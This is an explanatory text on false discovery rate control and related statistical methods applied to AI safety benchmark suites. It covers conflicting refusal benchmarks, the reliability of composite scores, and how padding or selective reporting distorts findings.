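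Controlling an error rate does not help when a model can score well without recognising danger. Suppose an evaluator tests the null hypothesis that a model's F1 is at most 0.6 and treats a rejection as evidence that the model recognises danger. With enough records, a model that always answers "unsafe" would pass. This would count as a true discovery because the model's F1 is above 0.6, even though the model does not distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

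### Refusal benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had a much larger sample of 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Item response theory comes from human testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question:

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

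Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three traits explained 77%, and the paper calls them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation of 0.01). Three may not be the right number of traits, since one version of the test for it favoured two. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, *AdvBench* and *Health-ORSC*, are the only two scored by searching answers for set phrases, so that trait may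 partly reflect the scoring method.

The clearest obstacle to a composite score is the disagreement among benchmarks of refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The three correlations average −0.18. Taking a simple mean of the three benchmarks would therefore cancel out much of the difference between models.

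Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing, raises the average correlation to 0.78. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the parts of a composite measure the same thing, is then 0.91, which is usually considered excellent. But the new score measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would get the highest possible mark. Evaluators want models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The original orientation reflects both aims, but they conflict in practice, so no choice of signs makes the composite both consistent and a good measure of what evaluators want.

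The ranking of models by average score also depends on how many benchmarks test harmful requests and how many test harmless ones. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 60% and answers 90%. With one benchmark of each kind, the lenient model averages 75% and the strict model 67.5%. If a second harmful-request benchmark with the same results is added, the strict model leads with 76.7% to the lenient model's 70%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any average. Agent benchmarks are even less balanced, since only one of the 40 in the catalogue by Li and colleagues explicitly measures over-refusal.

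For BH, a benchmark's orientation matters only when the evaluator writes the null hypothesis. If test 4 in the running example measures over-refusal and the evaluator mistakenly treats refusals as safe, its p-value changes from 0.019 to about 0.98, and BH makes three discoveries instead of four. If the null is written correctly, the conflict between the benchmarks doesn't weaken BH's guarantee, because the conflict is a correlation across models and the suite tests only one model. An evaluator can report without contradiction that a model refuses too few harmful requests and too many harmless ones, whereas an average of the two rates could look acceptable.

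### How reliable is an average of four benchmarks?

Gringras's scaffolding study can be used to test a composite directly because it ran the same six models on all four of its benchmarks (bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal), with a direct prompt and inside three scaffolds. The current version leaves out 2,696 of the 62,808 answers collected, whereas an earlier version used them all. The table shows how much of the variation in safe and unsafe answers each factor explains. Entries with a cross between two factors show how much the effect of one depends on the other.

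| Source of variation | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 74.7% | 77.6% |

To judge whether the benchmarks can be combined, we can compare the model share, which reflects differences between models that hold across benchmarks, with the model × benchmark share, which reflects differences that change from one benchmark to the next. In the current version of Gringras's paper, these are 1.5% and 1.9%, so a model's average is somewhat less informative than its results on individual benchmarks. Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice of scaffold, but that does not show whether the benchmarks can be combined. If every model scored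 40 points lower on sycophancy than on bias, the benchmark share would be large, but both benchmarks would rank the models identically.

The small scaffold share also hides effects that cancel out. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task into parts and merges the answers, lowered truthfulness scores by about 19 points on average and raised over-refusal scores by about 8. On sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Pooling also hides smaller differences. When Gringras pooled the four benchmarks, a second scaffold, in which a critic reviews each answer, was equivalent to direct prompting within 2 points, but he could establish equivalence on only one of the benchmarks separately.

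To measure the reliability of a composite, he uses the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' average scores that would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. With four of each, it is

G = V / (V + B/4 + S/4 + E/16)

V is the variance between models that holds across all conditions, B and S are the variances of the model × benchmark and model × scaffold effects, and E is the remaining variance. The current estimate of the average's reliability is 0.251. The 95% interval runs from 0, which would make the average useless for ranking models, to 0.879, which would be good enough for most purposes.

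An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a reliability of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. The estimate changed because Gringras later found that 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the post, Gemini had the lowest share of non-sycophantic answers, at 6.0%. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers 89.2% of the time on the other three benchmarks, so the error made one of the safest models look like the worst on sycophancy and exaggerated the disagreement between benchmarks.

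Removing the records left Gemini without sycophancy results, so the estimate of 0.251 uses only the other five models. A different method that keeps Gemini's remaining results gives 0.37. The current analysis still gives 0.00 on the data from before the exclusions, which supports the idea that correcting the data changed the result. Even so, the post's conclusion was too strong, because its interval already included fairly high reliability.

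Five models are too few to estimate this coefficient well. The interval comes from resampling the five models 10,000 times with replacement, which can produce only 126 different sets. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included, and dropping sycophancy raises it to 0.58. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient from 0.251 to 0.51. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 50 benchmarks, assuming that the new benchmarks resemble the present four and that 0.251 is correct, which the interval leaves very uncertain.

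### Consequences for class-specific false discovery rates

The large benchmark share in Gringras's analysis matters more for false discovery rates than for rankings, because it shows that pass rates differ greatly between benchmarks. If an evaluator set a limit of 10% unsafe answers on all four benchmarks, nearly every sycophancy discovery would be true, because the models in the study gave sycophantic answers about two-thirds of the time when prompted directly. Most false discoveries would come from the other benchmarks. Setting a separate limit for each benchmark could reduce that imbalance or make it worse, so an evaluator has to judge how common flaws are using the limits in use as well as the raw scores.

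Question format can change the share of unsafe answers just as much. Gringras gave five models the same bias questions with and without answer options. The models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open form. According to the earlier post, the models were within 8.4 points of each other in multiple-choice form and within 2.5 in open form, so with a 10% limit on unsafe answers, all five would fail in the first format and pass in the second. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. A null hypothesis about bias must therefore specify both the question format and the scoring method.

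The judge is also less of a problem for comparisons between models than for tests against a fixed limit. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which one language model (the auditor) questions the model under test and another (the judge) grades the conversation. They measured the influence of each on the score after setting aside the effects of the other two, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The model under test accounted for 52%, the auditor for 28% and the judge for 25%. Reliable judges mostly disagreed about the overall level of the scores, and this largely cancels when the same judge grades two models. It doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares one model with a fixed limit, as in the ten-test suite. But changing the auditor also affected comparisons between models.

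Their results come from a single set of eight scenarios, so they may not hold for other hazards. When Gautam and colleagues used the tool to compare two models for Norwegian public services, which one was safer depended on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk. The tool reports both an average severity score and the share of critical failures, because a good average can hide a few severe failures. An evaluator could test both measures in one family of hypotheses, but combining them into a single score would require a weight for each.

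None of these studies has enough models to estimate a separate false discovery rate for each benchmark with confidence. If each model provides one test per benchmark, each benchmark is a class of 134 tests in the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and of 5 to 22 tests in the other studies. Efron's warning about classes with fewer than a few hundred cases applies to all of them. Combining the four refusal-strictness benchmarks would give 536 tests, but flaws may not be equally common in all four, because strict models tend to fail OR-Bench-Hard and lenient ones tend to fail the other three. Many of the models are also closely related (the full roster includes 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family) and probably share flaws, so the 536 tests would provide less information about how common flaws are than 536 unrelated ones.

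## How does adding easy or redundant tests change the findings?

Every BH threshold depends on m, the number of tests in the family, so adding tests can change the verdicts on existing ones even if the new tests provide no new information about the model. Padding means adding tests whose outcome is nearly certain in advance, or near-copies of existing tests. Depending on how the added tests come out, padding can hide real flaws or cause doubtful ones to be reported.

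### Easy tests hide flaws

An evaluator might expand the ten-test suite with tests the model is sure to pass, such as harmful requests so crude that every current model refuses them. Under a flaw-finding null, these tests have p-values above 0.5, so they produce no discoveries. But they increase m, the number of tests, which lowers every threshold.

| Easy tests added | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Discoveries at q = 0.05 |
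|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | tests 1 and 2 |
| 30 | 0.00125 | test 1 |
| 90 | 0.0005 | none |

Adding one easy test removes test 4 from the findings, because its threshold falls from 0.020 to 0.018, below its p-value of 0.019. Adding three easy tests also removes test 3, adding 16 removes test 2, and adding 41 removes test 1.

The FDR guarantee doesn't prevent easy tests from hiding real flaws. In the earlier scenario, the model has real flaws on tests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the FDR is 2.5%. Adding ten easy tests halves the FDR to 1.25%, because each of the five true nulls in the original suite now contributes 0.05/20 instead of 0.05/10, and the easy tests contribute nothing. But the evaluator now misses three real flaws instead of two. With 90 easy tests, the FDR is 0.25% and the evaluator misses all five.

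A suite can gain easy tests without anyone intending it. A benchmark that separated good models from bad ones when it was new becomes an easy test once nearly every model does well on it, as has happened with all five benchmarks in HELM Safety. If the limit on unsafe answers stays the same, a new model will almost certainly stay within it.

### Copies of a known flaw admit doubtful results

Suppose the evaluator instead adds ten near-copies of test 1, with slightly reworded prompts, all with p-values of about 0.001. The family again has 20 tests, but 11 of them rank ahead of test 2. Test 5 moves from fifth place to fifteenth, where the threshold is 15 × 0.05/20 = 0.0375. Its p-value of 0.030 passes, so BH now rejects the same five of the original ten nulls that an uncorrected analysis would reject, and adding only three near-copies would have had the same effect.

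In the scenario above, test 5 detects a real flaw, so the padding happens to help. A false alarm with a p-value of 0.030 would also have entered the list.

Adding more copies can never make test 6 significant, because its p-value is 0.09 and BH never rejects a null hypothesis with a p-value above q. At worst, adding copies undoes BH's correction and leaves each test with the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

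In a large suite, the share of tests that are certain discoveries matters more than their number. Dickhaus (2008), in *False Discovery Rate and Asymptotics*, studied suites in which a fixed share of the tests have p-values of zero, making them certain discoveries, and the number of tests grows without limit. BH's cut-off settles between q multiplied by that share and q. If q is 0.05 and half the tests are certain discoveries, the cut-off for the rest is at least 0.025, however many there are. Bonferroni's threshold would shrink towards zero as the number of tests grew.

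### The direction of the null

Both examples use flaw-finding nulls. Under safety-claiming nulls, an easy test is a hazard on which the model is obviously safe, so its p-value is close to 0 and it is certain to be a discovery. Adding easy tests then has the opposite effect on the other tests.

| Tests added | Under flaw-finding nulls | Under safety-claiming nulls |
|---|---|---|
| The model is obviously acceptable | Hide flaws | Admit doubtful safety claims |
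| The model is obviously unacceptable | Admit doubtful flaws | Hide real demonstrations of safety |

A developer who wants a favourable report therefore gains from adding easy tests, whichever null hypothesis the evaluator uses. Someone who wants an unfavourable report gains from adding tests the model is known to fail.

Adding easy tests does more harm when rejecting a null hypothesis means declaring the model safe on that hazard. Suppose a model is exactly at the unacceptable limit on ten hazards, with independent tests, and the evaluator adds hazards on which the model is certain to be cleared.

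| Certain clearances added | FDR of the whole list | Chance of wrongly clearing at least one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Unlimited | approaches 0% | approaches 40% |

Ten uncorrected tests would give the same 40% shown in the last row. Adding more padding lowers the FDR but weakens the protection against a wrong clearance.

### "Cheating with FDR"

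Helmut Finner and Markus Roters called this problem "cheating with FDR" in 2001. Their argument is about the false discovery rate itself, so it applies to any procedure that controls that rate.

1. Take k tests that are certain to give true discoveries, and add one test whose null hypothesis is true.
2. Let r be the probability that the evaluator rejects this last null.
3. When that happens, one of the k + 1 discoveries is false. Otherwise none is.
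4. The FDR is therefore r/(k + 1), which is at most α as long as r is at most (k + 1)α.

Suppose a developer has 19 easy demonstrations of safety, all certain to be true discoveries, and controls the false discovery rate (FDR) at α = 0.05. The developer could add a twentieth claim, for instance that the model won't help with biological weapons, without collecting any data. If that claim were always false, the FDR would still be exactly 5%, because one of the 20 discoveries would be false. The familywise error rate would be 100%, because every list would contain a false discovery.

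BH doesn't go this far. Its cut-off for the twentieth claim is 0.05, so in this example its FDR is 0.05/20, or 0.25%, well below what the criterion allows. But some procedures are designed to bring the FDR closer to the limit. Barber and Samworth mention a modification of BH by John Storey and colleagues that estimates the number of true nulls and relaxes the thresholds accordingly. A common version estimates that number by adding 1 to the count of p-values above 0.5 and doubling the result. If the twentieth p-value is 0.4, none of the 20 is above 0.5, so it estimates two true nulls. The procedure then runs BH at 0.05 × 20/2 = 0.5 and accepts the claim. So the cap at q protects only evaluators who use ordinary BH.

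Padding the suite with 19 easy hazards matters because readers already know the model is safe on them. A reader who skips those results is left with one claim, which has no 5% guarantee on its own.

### Redundant benchmarks and model rankings

Redundant tests also distort average scores. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how far models move in a ranking when a benchmark is duplicated. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, most of them tests of ability. They then added four exact copies of one benchmark and ranked the models again, repeating this separately for eight benchmarks.

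| Ranking method | Average movement | Largest movement of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.9 places | 127 places |
| Common ability scale, equal weights | 1.9 places | 73 places |
| Common ability scale, density weights | 0.6 places | 44 places |
| Common ability scale, known copies share one weight | 0.15 places | 5 places |

The common scale comes from fitting a curve to each benchmark, which allows for differences in difficulty. Density weighting then gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the list, including itself. A benchmark with four exact copies and no other similar benchmarks therefore gets a weight of 1/5, as does each copy.

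Density weighting can do worse than equal weights when models report different benchmarks. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, density weighting moved models by 0.76 places on average, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. The original score had a weight of 1/5 even for models without the copies, so that benchmark counted too little for them. When Lin and Lin instead computed each model's weights from the benchmarks it had reported, the average movement fell to 0.15 places.

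Their results concern rankings, so they don't show how often padding changes the outcome of a hypothesis test, but they do show that published collections contain redundant material. One leaderboard for models that read images averages scores from eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. MMStar takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista, and Lin and Lin found a question about a timetable that counts in both scores. An evaluator who put both benchmarks in one BH family as separate tests would count some of the same evidence twice.

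Finding such overlaps is harder than correcting for them. Lin and Lin checked 10,033 pairs of subtasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and 178 of the pairs shared questions. When they used an embedding model to rank the pairs by how similar their descriptions were, the average precision was 0.15, where 1 would be perfect and random ordering would give about 0.02. Matching short strings of letters did better, at 0.28, but still missed many overlaps. An evaluator who wants to group redundant tests should therefore compare the questions themselves.

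### Counting hazards instead of tests

One defence is to combine all the tests of a hazard into a single p-value and run BH on the hazards. The Simes method does this by sorting a hazard's n p-values and taking the smallest value of

p₍ₖ₎ · n/k

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest. If test 1 and its ten near-copies all have p-values of 0.001, their Simes p-value is also 0.001, because the factor n/k is 1 for the last of them. BH then has ten p-values again and makes the original four discoveries.

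Easy tests can still hide a flaw from this method. If the evaluator adds one easy version of every test, each hazard has two p-values, and for each of the first five hazards the Simes p-value is twice the smaller of the two. Tests 3 and 4 are then no longer significant, just as when BH treats all 20 tests separately. Pooling a hazard's prompts into one large test has the same weakness. If the evaluator expands test 2 with 100 prompts that the model is certain to answer safely, the result changes from 7 unsafe answers out of 100 to 7 out of 200, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.11.

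Engineers also can't tell from a combined p-value which version of the test failed. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) introduces a procedure that limits the FDR for individual tests and for groups of tests at the same time. A group counts as a false discovery if all its nulls are true but the procedure rejects at least one. The FDR for groups needs separate control because false discoveries can be spread across more groups than their number suggests. Suppose BH makes 50 true discoveries in ten groups and three false ones, each in a different group with no real effects. Then 3 of the 53 discoveries (5.7%) are false, but so are 3 of the 13 reported groups (23%). In the paper's simulations, which had 1,000 tests in 100 groups, BH kept the FDR for tests within its limit but not the FDR for groups.

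Running BH once on the tests and once on the groups can give contradictory lists. Barber and Ramdas show an example in which one group is a discovery although none of its tests is, while another contains a discovery but isn't one itself. Keeping only the results that both lists support would void both FDR guarantees, because removing results from a BH list can raise its FDR. The p-filter avoids this by choosing the two thresholds together.

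1. Compute the Simes p-value of each group.
2. Reject a test's null only if its own p-value is at most t and its group's Simes p-value is at most s.
3. Use the largest t and s for which m·t/(number of rejected tests) and G·s/(number of groups with a rejected test) are both at most q, where G is the number of groups.

With ten near-copies of test 1, there are 20 tests in ten groups. Test 5 is alone in its group, which ranks fifth, so the group threshold is 0.025 and its p-value of 0.030 is too high. The p-filter rejects 14 nulls in four groups, while BH rejects 15 in five. Both of the p-filter's guarantees hold for independent tests and for tests with the kind of positive correlation under which BH is valid. The groupings don't have to be nested, so an evaluator could group the same tests by hazard and also by language. But the p-filter never rejects more nulls than BH at the same q, so it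 can't detect a flaw that BH misses because easy tests were added.

Weights fixed in advance can also limit the influence of copies, provided they apply to the count of discoveries. Weighted BH, which divides each p-value by its weight, still counts every copy as a full discovery. If the 11 versions of test 1 shared the weight of one hazard, each of the other nine tests would have a weight of 2. Test 5 would then pass with any p-value up to 0.075, which is worse than using no weights. Counting each of the 11 versions as 1/11 of a discovery avoids this. Test 5 is then the fifth discovery out of a total weight of ten, and its threshold is 0.025, as it was before the padding. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (2017) draws on earlier work on weighting p-values and on weighting discoveries.

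The next table gives the number of original tests, or of their hazards, that count as discoveries at 0.05 under each method.

| Method | No padding | Ten easy tests | Ten near-copies of test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Simes p-value per hazard, then BH | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| p-filter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Each hazard counts once in total | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Holm | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the near-copies changes the result only for BH, but adding the easy tests reduces the number of discoveries under every method. The only way to prevent this is to keep the easy tests out of the family. The evaluator has to decide that before seeing the results, because dropping them afterwards would be selective inclusion.

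### Familywise control for the most serious claims

Under familywise error control, true discoveries can't offset a false one. With Holm's procedure, adding tests that are certain to be discoveries doesn't affect the results of the other tests. Holm's procedure rejects their null hypotheses first, then divides 0.05 by the number of tests that remain, as if the added tests had never been included.

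This matters most when discoveries clear a model on severe hazards. The earlier suite has 90 mild hazards, on which the model is obviously safe, and ten severe ones. The table gives the chance of wrongly clearing the model on at least one severe hazard, first when it is exactly at the unacceptable limit on all ten, and then when it is at the limit on nine and obviously safe on the tenth.

| Method at 0.05 | At the limit on all ten | Safe on one, at the limit on nine |
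|---|---|---|
| BH on all 100 tests | 37% | 35% |
| p-filter with a mild and a severe group | 5% | 35% |
| BH on the severe tests only | 5% | 9% |
| Holm on the severe tests only | 5% | 5% |

The p-filter works well in the first case because the whole severe group is a false discovery. In the second case, the single safe hazard makes the group a true discovery, so the p-filter no longer protects the other nine tests. Even a separate BH analysis goes above 5%, because the safe hazard acts as padding within the severe family. Only Holm stays at 5% in both cases.

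Holm finds fewer true results than BH, so BH is still useful for screening. Dickhaus applied BH at q = 0.05 to 393 protein measurements from two groups of mice, and treated the 47 discoveries as a first screening before stricter methods. A safety evaluator could likewise screen with BH, then retest the most serious findings on fresh prompts with Holm.

### Padding and honest breadth

Adding ten tests of neglected hazards, all of which the model handles well, also reduces the discoveries in the ten-test suite from four to two. BH uses only the p-values, so it can't distinguish these tests from padding. Unlike with padding, though, the evaluator didn't know the results beforehand, and the suite now supports a claim about more hazards.

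Lin and Lin compared adding new measurements with adding copies by simulating models with known abilities and keeping the total weight of each ability fixed. Adding four independent measurements of one ability reduced the average squared error of the scores by 10%, while adding four copies didn't reduce it at all. On their real data, rankings from the full collection of benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 with benchmarks they had held back, compared with 0.80 for rankings from a selection of ten.

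Penalising every pair of similar tests would therefore lose information. RULER, a benchmark for long texts, uses the same task designs at six lengths. Density weighting treats these almost as copies and gives them a combined weight of 2.6 instead of 6. But one model in the data, Apertus-8B-Instruct, scored 91.2% at the shortest length and 61.4% at one 16 times as long, so tests at different lengths don't measure the same thing. Similarly, a model might refuse harmful requests in nine languages and comply with the same requests in a tenth, so a safety evaluator can learn something by testing all ten.

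Evaluators can tell the difference by predicting each candidate test's outcome from the results of earlier models. If the prediction is nearly certain, the test can go into a separate family of routine checks with its own small error allowance. In the running example, the evaluator could use q = 0.049 for the ten original tests and q = 0.001 for ten routine checks. The combined list would still have an FDR of at most 5%, and all four discoveries would remain. If one of the checks failed with a p-value of 0.0001 or less, it would count as a discovery too.

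A test whose outcome is uncertain belongs in the family, and the evaluator can compensate for the stricter thresholds by collecting more data. With ten extra tests that reveal no flaws, test 4 needs a p-value of 0.010 instead of 0.020 to keep all four discoveries. If test 4's rate of unsafe answers stays the same, reaching that threshold takes about 26% more prompts, or about 92% more with 90 extra tests. These figures are probably too low, because effects selected as discoveries tend to be overestimated (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026), and a smaller true effect needs a larger sample.

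## How does choosing which tests to run or report change the findings?

In selective inclusion, an evaluator uses results to decide which tests to run, keep or report. This can fill a report with false discoveries or leave out real flaws, and the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) calculation looks correct either way. Selective inclusion differs from leaving a test out of the family because its outcome is predictable, which the evaluator decides before seeing any results.

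### Filtering before correction

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent tests on a model that is exactly at the limit on all of them. About five will have p-values of at most 0.05 by chance. If the evaluator runs BH at 0.05 on only those five, the threshold for the largest p-value is 5 × 0.05/5 = 0.05. All five were selected for having p-values of at most 0.05, so BH rejects all five null hypotheses. The evaluator can then report five findings as corrected for multiple testing, although all five are false positives. The FDR of this procedure is 99%, the chance that at least one of the 100 p-values is 0.05 or lower.

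In the ten-test suite, leaving out results can change the findings in either direction.

| Tests in the report | Discoveries with BH at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| All ten | tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Only those with p-values of at most 0.05 | tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| All except tests 9 and 10 | tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| All except test 1 | test 2 |
| All except tests 1 and 2 | none |

An evaluator can get a longer list of flaws by dropping the two most reassuring results, and a developer can get a clean report by dropping the two worst, because BH then flags none of the other eight.

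The simplest way to correct for the filtering is to count all the tests that the evaluator ran, which makes m 10 again in the running example. A reader who doesn't know that number can divide each reported p-value by the filter's cut-off. If the p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that pass a cut-off of 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and dividing by 0.05 makes them valid again. The five p-values in the example become 0.02, 0.08, 0.24, 0.38 and 0.60, and BH then makes no discoveries, compared with four when m is 10.

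### Omitted bad results

The FDR doesn't show whether a developer has left out bad results, because it measures false discoveries and not missed flaws. Outsiders can measure such omissions only if they know which tests were run. They can find this out for drug trials because companies register them with the regulator. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of 74 registered antidepressant studies. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative and another 5 as positive. In these two groups, 61% of the studies were positive, but 93% of the published ones were reported as positive.

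Nissen and colleagues also model what happens to readers who believe that they are seeing everything. Suppose a claim is false, each test supports it with probability α, and researchers publish all positive results but only a share ρ of the negative ones. The share of published tests that support the claim is then

α / (α + (1 − α)·ρ)

If α = 0.05 and only 3 of every 24 negative results are published (ρ = 3/24), 30% of the published tests of a false claim are positive, instead of 5%. If a test of a true claim comes out positive 80% of the time, readers' confidence in a false claim rises on average once ρ falls below about 9%. The model treats each published test as separate evidence about one claim, such as that an AI system is safe to release, so it fits a series of evaluations better than a single list of discoveries.

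Without a register, an outsider who finds no result for a hazard can't tell whether the developer omitted a bad result or never ran the test. The missing result is a reason to ask the developer, but it doesn't show that the developer hid anything.

### Highlighting part of a list

A report can include every test and still mislead if it highlights only some of the discoveries. In the earlier two-class example, false discoveries made up 3.4% of the pooled list but 38% of the discoveries from the refusal tests. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) describes this as a general limitation of FDR methods. Choosing a subset of the discoveries can raise the FDR above its limit, just as adding to the list can.

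Removing redundant findings can also raise the share that are false. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model helps with cybercrime and also that it helps write ransomware, and the evaluator deletes the general finding as redundant. The general finding is correct if the model helps with any kind of cybercrime, so the specific findings that remain are more likely to be false. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) gives a small example in which keeping only the most specific discoveries doubles the false share from 1/6 to 1/3.

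Familywise control doesn't have this problem, because if a list has no false discoveries, neither does any part of it. In the running example, Holm's procedure yields two discoveries, tests 1 and 2, and the 5% guarantee still holds if a journalist quotes only one of them.

### Testing only the promising families

Evaluators often look at all the results first and then examine the most alarming categories in detail. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show how much this can distort the error rate. They take 100 families of two tests each, with every null hypothesis true, and select the families whose smaller p-value is below 0.05. About 10% qualify. After Bonferroni's correction at 0.05 within each selected family, 51% of the selected families contain a false discovery, rather than the intended 5% or less. With 20 families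 of 100 tests each, nearly every family qualifies, and 4.9% of those selected contain a false discovery.

Their remedy is to test each selected family at a stricter level:

q × (number of selected families) / (number of families)

If an evaluator selects 5 of 20 families and wants a 5% limit, the level within each selected family is 0.05 × 5/20 = 0.0125. In the running example, suppose the evaluator selects the family of five tests of neglected behaviours (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6) and ignores the family of refusal tests. BH would give four discoveries in the selected family at 0.05, but it gives only three at the adjusted level of 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025, where test 5 is no longer a discovery.

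The guarantee covers the average false share over the selected families, not the false share in each one. No method could guarantee the latter, because if an evaluator selects a family for producing a discovery and all its null hypotheses are true, then all its discoveries are false.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the combined list of discoveries. Benjamini and Bogomolov describe 40 selected families, of which 36 have one true discovery each and the other four have ten discoveries each, half of them false. The average false share is 5%, but 20 of the 76 discoveries are false, or 26%. The average can also be higher than the combined share. If 20 families have one true and one false discovery each, and another 20 have 18 true ones each, the average is 25% and the combined share is 5%. A report needs the average if it discusses hazards one at a time and the combined share if it counts flaws.

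The adjustment is valid if the families are independent and each selected family's results don't affect how many other families are selected. It is also valid with Bonferroni or BH inside the families if all the p-values have the kind of positive correlation under which BH is valid and, for any given family, lower p-values in the others never reduce the number of families selected.

BH is this adjustment applied repeatedly, with each test as its own family. In the running example, five of the ten tests have p-values of at most 0.05, so the level becomes 0.05 × 5/10 = 0.025. Four tests meet that level, so it becomes 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02. The same four pass again, so the procedure stops and they are BH's discoveries.

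### Limits on false discoveries in any chosen subset

Sometimes an evaluator can't say in advance which discoveries will deserve attention. Goeman and Solari use closed testing to let the evaluator choose any subset after seeing the results and then calculate how many of its entries may be false.

1. For every set of tests, test the hypothesis that all the null hypotheses in the set are true. Ten tests form 1,023 such sets.
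2. Reject a set only if its own test and the tests of all larger sets that contain it are significant at 0.05.
3. In the chosen subset of discoveries, find the largest set that step 2 did not reject. Its size is the maximum number of false discoveries, with 95% confidence.

The argument depends on the set of all true nulls. The test of this set wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When that test doesn't reject, step 2 can't reject any set made up entirely of true nulls, because the set of all true nulls contains every such set. The false discoveries in the chosen subset are one such set, so their number can't exceed the limit. The limit then holds for every possible subset at once, so the evaluator may try many and keep the most interesting.

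The limits depend on how the evaluator tests each set. The table compares the Simes method with Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together and requires them to be independent.

| Subset of the ten-test suite | False at most (Simes) | False at most (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests 1 to 4 (the BH list) | 2 | 1 |
| Tests 1 to 5 (no correction) | 3 | 1 |

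Simes's method is better at confirming the strongest flaws individually. Fisher's method combines moderate evidence better, so it shows that at least four of the first five tests found real flaws, but it can individually confirm only the flaw found by test 1. An evaluator has to choose between the methods before seeing the results.

This can reveal a problem that BH misses. Goeman and Solari analyse 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 upwards. Neither BH nor a familywise correction makes any discoveries. But three of the effects with low p-values (diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting, and inflammation of the mouth) concern the digestive tract. If the 16 tests are independent, closed testing with Fisher's method shows with 95% confidence that at least one of these three effects is real. A safety evaluator who notices weak signs of deception in three different tests could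 similarly show that at least one is real, but not which one.

Closed testing lets researchers choose which results to report after seeing the data, but it can then support weaker conclusions than if they had chosen in advance. In one example, a computer procedure picked four of ten body measurements as predictors of weight. Closed testing of all ten showed that at least one of the four was a real predictor. If the researchers had chosen those four in advance, it would have shown that at least two were. Testing every set of hypotheses also becomes impractical beyond 20 to 30 tests, though shortcuts exist for both the Simes and Fisher methods.

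### Filters chosen in advance

If the evaluator knows how the final list will be shortened, but not which entries will remain, Katsevich and colleagues offer a version of BH that allows for it. Their procedure, Focused BH, uses the largest p-value threshold t for which

m·t / (number of discoveries left after filtering) ≤ q

Ordinary BH divides by the number of discoveries before filtering, so it takes credit for entries that the reader will never see.

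Suppose tests 1 and 2 cover the same hazard and the evaluator has decided to report only the strongest result for each hazard. Filtering the BH list leaves tests 1, 3 and 4. At t = 0.019, however, the formula gives 10 × 0.019/3 = 0.063, which is above 0.05. The largest threshold that qualifies is 0.004, with 10 × 0.004/1 = 0.04. Only test 1 remains at that threshold, so removing the redundant test 2 also removes tests 3 and 4.

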